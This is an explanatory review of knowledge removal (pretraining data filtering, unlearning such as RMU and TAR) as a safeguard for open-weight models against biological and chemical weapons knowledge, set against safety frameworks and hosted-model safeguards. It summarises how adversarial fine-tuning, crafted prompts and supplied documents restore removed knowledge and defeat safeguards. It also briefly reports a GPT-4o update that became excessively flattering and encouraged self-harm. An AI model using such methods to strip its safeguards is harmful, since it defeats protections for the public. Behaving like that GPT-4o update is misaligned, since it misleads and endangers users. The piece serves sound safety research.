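# Knowledge removal as a safeguard in AI safety frameworks and open-weight release decisions

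## What is knowledge removal, and why do open weights make it matter?

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave an AI model without specified hazardous knowledge, mainly the biological and chemical knowledge a person would need to make a weapon. The two main approaches are data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the data before training, and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Both matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because most of developers' other protections stop working once a model is on someone else's computer.

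### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and scientific papers. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights a little to improve later ones. The model learns facts without anyone entering them one by one, because knowing some chemistry makes the next line of a chemistry textbook much easier to predict. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward.

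Later stages, known together as post-training, mostly shape behaviour. The developer trains the model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training can also add ability, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent improvements increasingly come from it. The model also learns to refuse during post-training. The developer pairs harmful requests with answers that decline them, and training on these pairs makes refusals more likely.

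Suppose, to take a harmless case, that a developer wanted a model that could not help anyone bake sourdough bread.

Refusal training teaches a model that was trained on thousands of sourdough recipes not to share them, but the recipes are still in the weights. A user may still get one by finding the right wording (a "jailbreak") or by training the model to stop refusing.

With unlearning, the developer takes that same model and trains it further until it answers sourdough questions no better than by guessing. It is hard to tell from those answers whether the extra training destroyed the knowledge or only blocked the usual routes to it. Casper and colleagues note that short bouts of further training have repeatedly undone unlearning, which suggests that the knowledge was often still there.

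With data filtering, the developer removes the recipes from the training data before pretraining, perhaps by searching for words such as "levain", so the model never reads them. The filter will also remove a history of San Francisco bakeries, miss a few recipes with odd names, and leave in everything about flour, yeast and fermentation, from which a capable enough model might work out what was removed. Still, a jailbreak gets little from a model that hasn't learned the recipes. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, starts from that intuition. Its filtered models were harder to retrain than models with safeguards added afterwards.

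Filtering does not stop a user from pasting a sourdough recipe into the conversation and asking for help with step four. This is an example of retrieval, which means giving a model documents or search results to use when it answers. Retrieval supplies what the weights lack. EleutherAI found that filtered models answered nearly as well as unfiltered ones when given the relevant text. Filtering also does not stop anyone from training the model further to teach it to bake. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore or add a harmful capability; OpenAI calls its own test of this "malicious fine-tuning". Tamper resistance is the amount of compute, data and skill needed to undo a safeguard in this way once the weights are public. It is always a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical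 aim is to make this difficult.

Developers train biological models mainly on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. These models learn patterns in sequences rather than written instructions, so they raise the same questions in a different form.

### What a hosted model has that a downloaded one lacks

Most people use leading models as a hosted service. They send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back, without access to the weights. The developer can therefore intervene at several points to keep a dangerous answer from reaching the user.

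OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one such arrangement. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, in July 2025 with a full set of biological safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology. It also added two classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A fast one checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. The classifiers monitor all of the product's traffic, scanning user messages, calls to outside tools and final outputs. Automated systems and human reviewers also check conversations for attempted misuse. OpenAI bans the accounts involved, tries to stop banned people from returning under new names, and in extreme cases may notify the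 police. A separate team patches jailbreaks as they are discovered.

The layers are separate in practice. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. An early variant with the biological classifiers off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. With the full production safeguards on, the model refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that also refused without the classifiers. The early variant, then, relied mostly on the classifiers for its refusals, and someone who downloads a model does not have to run them.

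Layering safeguards also compensates for the weakness of any single one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said in a November update that sophisticated attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. On a hosted service, those attempts are recorded. OpenAI concluded that someone trying to cause serious biological harm would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, which gives reviewers many chances to notice. If that person runs the same model on their own computer, they can probe it for as long as they like without the developer seeing.

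The table sets out what happens to each safeguard when the weights become public.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Developer's servers | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring and human review | Developer's servers | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans and identity checks | Developer's servers | There are no accounts |
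| Patches and withdrawal | Developer's servers | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Refusal training | The weights | Travels with the model; fine-tuning can strip it |
| Unlearning | The weights | Travels with the model; fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back |
| Data filtering | The training data | The gap travels with the model; someone has to fill it |

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and no later effort can make up for that. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update made GPT-4o, a hosted model, excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026),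 a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, says that the test results that trigger concern before release should be set more conservatively for open weights, because no later safeguard will compensate for a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

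Tse and colleagues accept that tampering with the largest models takes serious hardware and expertise, and they expect the risk at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they also observe that a tampered version can spread like any other file. The difficulty of tampering therefore protects less than it first appears to, because many unskilled people can download a model that one skilled person has tampered with.

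The simplest solution would be to keep such weights private, but that would give up the benefits of publishing them. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and spread control of the technology beyond a few companies. If removal worked well enough, a developer could publish a model that is useful for almost everything but poor at the tasks that make publication dangerous.

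### Safety frameworks and the "High" threshold

Developers use their safety frameworks to judge whether removal works well enough. These published policies tie dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required before development or release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, lists recurring features, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

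A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the dangers it tracks. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

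In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats".

A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which would seem to include a biology undergraduate but not every member of the public. "Counterfactual" means that the help must make a difference beyond what the person could have done without the model. OpenAI fixes the comparison at "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", which includes search engines, papers and textbooks but no modern chatbot. "Known" threats are those that already exist. A model falls under Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, with the right equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

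Because the baseline is set at 2021, a model that reaches High stays High even if a rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI considers other models later, when it assesses marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and sources. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

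*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, points out that the definition doesn't specify whether the threshold means enabling one novice in ten thousand or all of them. In practice OpenAI has leaned towards caution, treating ChatGPT agent as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

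OpenAI may change or remove this wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after an upcoming model came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the biological definition almost word for word as the second of its three tiers. Its example is advice comparable to talking to a subject-matter expert and good enough for successful troubleshooting.

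### Two grounds for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews each significant launch, can clear a model in two ways. It can find that the model has not crossed the threshold, in which case it may recommend no further action, or that the model has crossed it but the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Company leadership then makes the final decision. Knowledge removal could support either finding. It is unsettled whether safety frameworks, government guidance and codes of practice allow it to be used for either one, and whether it can justify publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise have crossed a biological or chemical threshold.

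Refusal training cannot qualify a model as below High capability, because OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that rarely refuses, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. A model trained on filtered data has no equivalent version to test unless the developer trains a second model on the unfiltered data. If the filtered model does badly, it may simply be less capable. Unlearning is harder to assess, because a model that fails the test may still hold the knowledge in a recoverable form. The framework partly addresses this problem. Releasing weights can count as a new deployment that needs its own review, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of how testing should change when the weights will be public. A "below High" rating should then hold for the versions an adversary could make from the model, as well as for the model as released.

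Under the second heading, the developer accepts that the capability would be dangerous and has to show what prevents harm. For malicious users, OpenAI recognises three kinds of claim: that users cannot elicit the capability, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer make the last two claims. It can still make the first, and OpenAI's examples of safeguards that might support it include unlearning and data filtering. Anyone who downloads the model can remove or leave out most of the other safeguards OpenAI lists, such as trained refusals and steering the model while it runs.

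A developer that treats removal as lowering capability has to trust its own tests to find anything fine-tuning could restore, while one that treats it as a safeguard has to estimate how much effort restoring the knowledge would take and decide how much is enough. OpenAI's standard of "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold.

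## Does filtering the training data keep a language model ignorant after release?

Filtering the training data is partly effective. In the experiments published so far, small language models that had never read hazardous material did badly on questions about it, but further training or a document pasted into the prompt could make up for at least some of the missing knowledge. All of these experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and the models were much weaker than those that might cross a biological or chemical threshold.

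### How a filter finds what to remove

Pretraining data can run to hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for people to read, and having a large model read them all would cost too much, so developers need a cheap way to find the few they want to remove. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford, gives the fullest public description of such a method.

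The filter first searches each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. To build the list, the group started with about 15,000 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP, a set of test questions on weapons-related knowledge, had flagged as related to biological threats. It used a large open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract the technical terms from each paper and check that each term related to biological risk. The group then dropped terms that appeared too often in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The list still includes "microcephaly" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that biologists use to make cells glow, so it catches plenty of ordinary science. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data.

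A classifier can then check the documents that the word search flagged. EleutherAI trained a small language model on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and discarded anything with an estimated probability above about 1%. The whole filtering process used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model.

The group compared several combinations of the two steps. Its "strong filter" uses only the word search and discards every document the search flags. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final part, when developers switch to a smaller amount of higher-quality text. The "weak filter" does the same in the main part but adds the classifier in the final part, where it discards 5.0% of documents.

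Many of the discarded documents had nothing to do with weapons. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. On labelled test documents, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only about half of what it flagged was hazardous. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, and it did not measure the error rate on the real training data, which would have required labelling much of it.

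Anthropic faced the same trade-off between accuracy and cost. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of spotting text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled examples, so they used Claude to write harmful and harmless ones. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of what counts as harmful was the most accurate method on these examples, but running it over all the training data would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained for the job scored 0.94, against 0.96 for Sonnet, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

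They then tried filtering with the small model first and Sonnet second. The AI model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. In the end they used the small model alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the examples Claude wrote were too unlike real web pages for the classifier scores to be informative. If so, a developer can't judge a filter by its accuracy on test documents, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out what the filter does.

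Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents. But an otherwise harmless page can contain a dangerous passage, and a model can learn from that passage. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

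Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. To get training examples, they used a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to recognisable subjects. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens to catch all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. One version of the filter leaves the medical tokens in the text but never trains the model to predict them. The other, called removal, replaces them with a placeholder.

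### What the filtered models no longer know

EleutherAI trained its 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on the WMDP biology questions, which cover facts that are related to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. Models can answer many of these questions without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other models all correctly answered the same third or so of the questions when shown only the four options. EleutherAI dropped those questions. It also tried a second format, where guessing still gets 25%, in which the model rates each answer separately and the one it rates most likely counts as its choice.

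| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

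The filtered models scored at or barely above chance in the second format, but about ten points above chance in the multiple-choice format. They may have learned some of the material from documents the filter missed, or they may have been good at ruling out unlikely answers. The group also tested whether the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered ones because filtering had left them less used to multiple-choice tests. It gave both sets of models extra practice, and both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

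Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The unfiltered models scored 33.7% on WMDP questions and the filtered models 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if measured from the 25% expected from guessing, since the margin above guessing fell from about nine points to about six. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the margin on multiple-choice questions. But Anthropic's unfiltered model, which the company describes only as medium-sized, was hardly better than guessing, so there was little knowledge for a filter to remove.

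Rathi and Radford trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as a filtered one. At the largest size, it would take less than one seven-thousandth of the compute used for the token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth of that used for the document-filtered model. Both gaps widened as model size increased.

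The gap also appeared in the models' answers. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token removal cut the rate of answers that Claude judged correct at least tenfold on the sort of health questions people type into a search engine. One model began its answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The figure of 7,000 compares two ways of training a model from scratch, so it doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo. Someone who downloads a filtered model already has its knowledge of grammar, biology and general facts, and only has to add the medical knowledge.

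### What filtering costs in harmless abilities

Filtering lowers scores on broad tests very little. In *Deep Ignorance*, the weak filter left general knowledge scores unchanged, and the strong filter lowered them by less than two points. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology at the setting they chose, though their mathematics results were too noisy to show much. When they filtered more aggressively, ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. Rathi and Radford also saw a slight dip in biology and none in less related subjects.

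These averages leave out the subjects where users are most likely to notice a loss. EleutherAI tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the knowledge it wanted to keep out of the models. That is a reasonable way to test a filter, but it does not count lost virology knowledge as a drawback. The filter discarded papers that a hospital or vaccine laboratory might well want a model to be trained on, including a study of hepatitis B patients and a review of whether infections help to cause Crohn's disease.

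Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of hosted models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a version with the full knowledge. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later at a reasonable cost. But if a vaccine laboratory can cheaply reteach virology to an open-weight model, so can anyone else with the same data.

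Contrary to researchers' expectations, token filtering did not make it harder to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject. Earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes harder to train to refuse toxic requests, perhaps because they needed to know about toxic content to recognise it. Rathi and Radford gave their models refusal training on medical questions. The token-removal model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used harmfully.

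EleutherAI's researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but does little about general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested another group's model, trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered model. Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons seems to be the precise kind, for which filtering works better.

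### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

Adversarial fine-tuning is the most important test for open weights. EleutherAI trained its finished models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the unwanted subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. Each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. Safeguards in earlier studies had usually failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models kept "substantial resistance" until the end of the test. EleutherAI estimates that this is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training achieved.

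The study mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and better on multiple-choice questions. The group then trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-breaking models quickly started answering hazardous questions again. Nothing in the new text could have taught them the answers, so they must have had the knowledge all along. The filtered models did not change. This is the study's best evidence that filtering works in a fundamentally different way. The difference matters in practice because companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

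The researchers also trained models on false biology that Claude produced by rewriting real papers. They expected this to make retraining even harder, but it mostly failed. In several tests, these models did better on the hazardous questions than models with filtering alone.

They are fairly modest about their main result, writing that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be finding good data to train on. Their tests used a ready-made collection of papers, whereas someone building a weapon would have to assemble dangerous material and know enough to recognise it. How much the quality of that material would matter is an open question.

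Token filtering withstands retraining better than document filtering, but Rathi and Radford's figures for document filtering are much less encouraging than EleutherAI's. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as one treated with a standard unlearning method, while the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much. With both filtering and unlearning, larger models needed less retraining relative to the compute originally used to train them, though unlearning weakened faster with size.

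In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress medical knowledge using the documents that their filter had removed. Once every 50 steps throughout pretraining, they reversed the usual weight update on some of these documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

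| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Retraining the largest model took 20 times as much text after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with every increase in model size. Suppression also did less collateral damage relative to its intended effect: the largest model's loss in biology was about a seventh of its loss in medicine, compared with about a third for filtering alone. The loss in biology itself was slightly larger with suppression than with filtering alone.

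Still, these amounts of text are tiny. Two million tokens is perhaps fifteen or twenty books, and the model with document filtering alone needed about one. Glarou and Jaggi report that every method they tried failed within the test, and that the best one failed after retraining on text equal to 0.01% of the pretraining data. The advantage also shrank on actual medical questions. When they kept retraining the two largest models, the token-filtered versions caught up with the suppressed ones by the end.

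The effect of document filtering lasted through 300 million tokens of further training in one study but wore off after 100,000 in another. This is probably due in part to what the researchers measured. EleutherAI asked questions with right and wrong answers. The two medical studies measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which will improve as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of such papers, perhaps long before it has learned much medicine. The models also differed in size and in how much text they had been trained on. Neither number is therefore a reliable estimate of the effort needed to restore a dangerous ability. Models of biological sequences look easier still to retrain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored what filtering had removed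 with very little effort.

### Giving the model the missing text

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested its models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking helped against this, since models with that safeguard often failed to give the answer even when the summary contained it. Combining it with filtering therefore covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the text, no combination of safeguards worked.

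The group argues that retrieval is less worrying because a person could find the same hazardous text that a search tool can, so the model adds little. This is true of the questions it used, which it designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary. But OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, who often can't make sense of a paper even after they have found it. A model that explains a method, compares it with others and suggests why the last attempt failed does more than a search engine. The experiment doesn't measure how well a filtered model would do this.

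The University of Oxford (2025) headed part of its announcement of the study "A major advance for global AI governance". Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering, is more cautious, writing that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety". He worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. He thinks the robust solution would be a model that can neither learn the knowledge nor reason about it when given it, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

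### What the tests leave out

Among the models in these experiments whose size is public, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than fifteen times as many. The difference in ability is bigger than the parameter counts suggest, because EleutherAI stopped training once its unfiltered model could answer half of the full set of WMDP questions. On the harder set, that model got 43% right, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, got 65%.

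Filtering may become more or less effective as models grow. In the medical experiments, filtering and suppression both had a larger effect on bigger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, whereas a developer working at the frontier has no stronger model to label its data. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can make up for a poor classifier by discarding more text, but then the model gets worse at everything.

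Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge, so the medical results could overstate or understate how well filtering would work. Medical text is common, which gives a filter plenty of examples to learn from, while hazardous text is rare and harder to define. But retraining a filtered model is also easier in medicine, because anyone can download millions of medical papers and hazardous material is much harder to obtain. The WMDP questions are closer to weapons knowledge but test only whether a model can recall or recognise facts. None of these experiments had people attempt a laboratory task with a filtered model's help, which would be closer to what a capability threshold describes.

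The experiments provide even less evidence on whether a strong model could work out the filtered material from the college biology and chemistry left in its training data. EleutherAI's models could hardly have done so, because they were not trained as assistants, had no tools, and answered one short question at a time. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not keep working as models improve.

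Rathi and Radford see some protection even then. A model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer will write many more steps than one that remembers it, and those steps give a monitoring system more to catch. That would help on a hosted service, but not once someone has downloaded the weights.

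## Can knowledge be removed from a model that has already learned it?

The methods published so far cannot reliably remove knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning can lower a model's score on hazardous questions almost to chance, but a small amount of further training usually restores most of the lost performance. Developers keep working on it because filtering the training data only helps before a model is trained. Without unlearning, a company that discovers its new model contains too much knowledge of virology would have to filter the data and train again from the start.

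### How the WMDP method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented a method for removing knowledge that much of the later research builds on or tries to break. The paper also introduced a benchmark of 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists wrote the questions, and reviewers removed anything they considered sensitive.

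The method uses two collections of text. The forget set consists of biology papers related to the questions, and the retain set of ordinary Wikipedia articles. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. Unlearning picks one layer and trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations there, while other text produces the same activations as before. In the version that became standard, called RMU, the useless target is a random direction. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

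L = ‖A′(f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖A′(r) − A(r)‖²

Here A is the original model's activations, A′ is the activations of the model in training, f is text from the forget set, r is text from the retain set, and u is the random direction. The number c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets the weight given to preserving the activations on retain text. The first term is small when the activations on hazardous biology text have been pushed that far along u, which disrupts the model's processing of the text. The second is small when the activations on unrelated text, such as an article about a composer, match the original model's.

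An earlier version used a less arbitrary target. It compared the model's activations when told it was a novice at a topic with its activations when told it was an expert, and pushed towards the novice activations. This cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points. On a larger model, Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and the general knowledge score by about four points. Biology scores fell to similar levels on 122 questions that the team had held back as too sensitive to publish, so the effect wasn't limited to the published questions.

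The method was less precise than it appears from these averages. It removed much of Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology, partly because the retain set contained little biology. Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of harmless biology papers, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. They also left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

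"The WMDP Benchmark" gave some evidence that unlearning had removed hazardous biology knowledge from a Yi model. A simple classifier trained to read answers from the unlearned model's activations did barely better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. However, the paper proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models, whose users can't retrain the weights at will, and its own experiments showed that fine-tuning on the forget set could bring the knowledge back.

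### Hidden or deleted

If a model answers hazardous questions again after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have exposed knowledge the model still had or taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two. They had a model unlearn a set of facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining contained nothing about the remaining fifth, any above-chance accuracy on it had to come from information still in the weights.

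Most of the knowledge was still there. The researchers tested three methods: RMU, reversing ordinary training on the forget set, and training the model on wrong answers. With all three, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy of a normal model that had received the same retraining. This measure somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the normal model gets 70% right on four-option questions, a model with none of the knowledge left would still score 36% by this measure, and a recovery of 88% corresponds to about 81% of the real knowledge. Retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the material to be retained fell to 25%.

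The one exception came when the researchers taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the model regained less than 35% of its accuracy, which is not much more than guessing would give. Knowledge that a model learns late may be shallower and easier to erase than what it learned in pretraining. Other researchers often test unlearning on such invented facts, so their results may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

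In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is any better than ordinary refusal training. They compared the unlearning method RMU with training the model to refuse questions on the same subjects, using Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. RMU lowered the score to 29.9% and refusal training to 27.9%. After brief fine-tuning on five examples, the RMU model scored 62.4% and the refusal-trained model 57.3%, so by this test the unlearned model was slightly easier to restore. Another unlearning method, NPO, which trains the model away from the right answers, was harder to reverse. The NPO model recovered only to 47.4%, but the method also lowered its general knowledge score by six points.

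The five examples came from the hazardous subject area, but ten examples of harmless biology did nearly as well, taking the RMU model to 61.6%. Ten harmless examples can't have taught the model hundreds of hazardous facts. Łucki and colleagues also found that certain words trigger RMU, which then scrambles everything that follows. That would explain why so little training undoes it, since disabling the trigger would leave the underlying knowledge intact.

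Their results are also a concern for hosted models. They raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% using specially constructed prompts, without changing the weights, although they needed access to the weights to find those prompts. However, some of the prompts that recovered the most answers left the model unable to hold a conversation, and when it could converse, its answers were often wrong.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of Llama 3 8B and attacked each in eleven ways. The table shows the best version from each method, with conversation quality scored from 0 to 1.

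| Method | Hazard-related biology after unlearning | After the most effective tampering | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
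| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 0.78 |

The fine-tuning behind these figures took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. EleutherAI's filtered models were still resistant after thousands of steps. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the models and training texts differed, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully.

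The study is also useful to developers who never release weights. For 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. The same was true for 60 of them when fine-tuning was compared with attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. A developer can't try every jailbreak someone might invent, but it can fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge a jailbreak might extract.

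### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR, the only method in the table that withstood tampering, was designed to do so. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights to make tampering less effective. The researchers reported that it was the first method to withstand the attacks they tried, and took this as a sign that tamper resistance for open weights was tractable.

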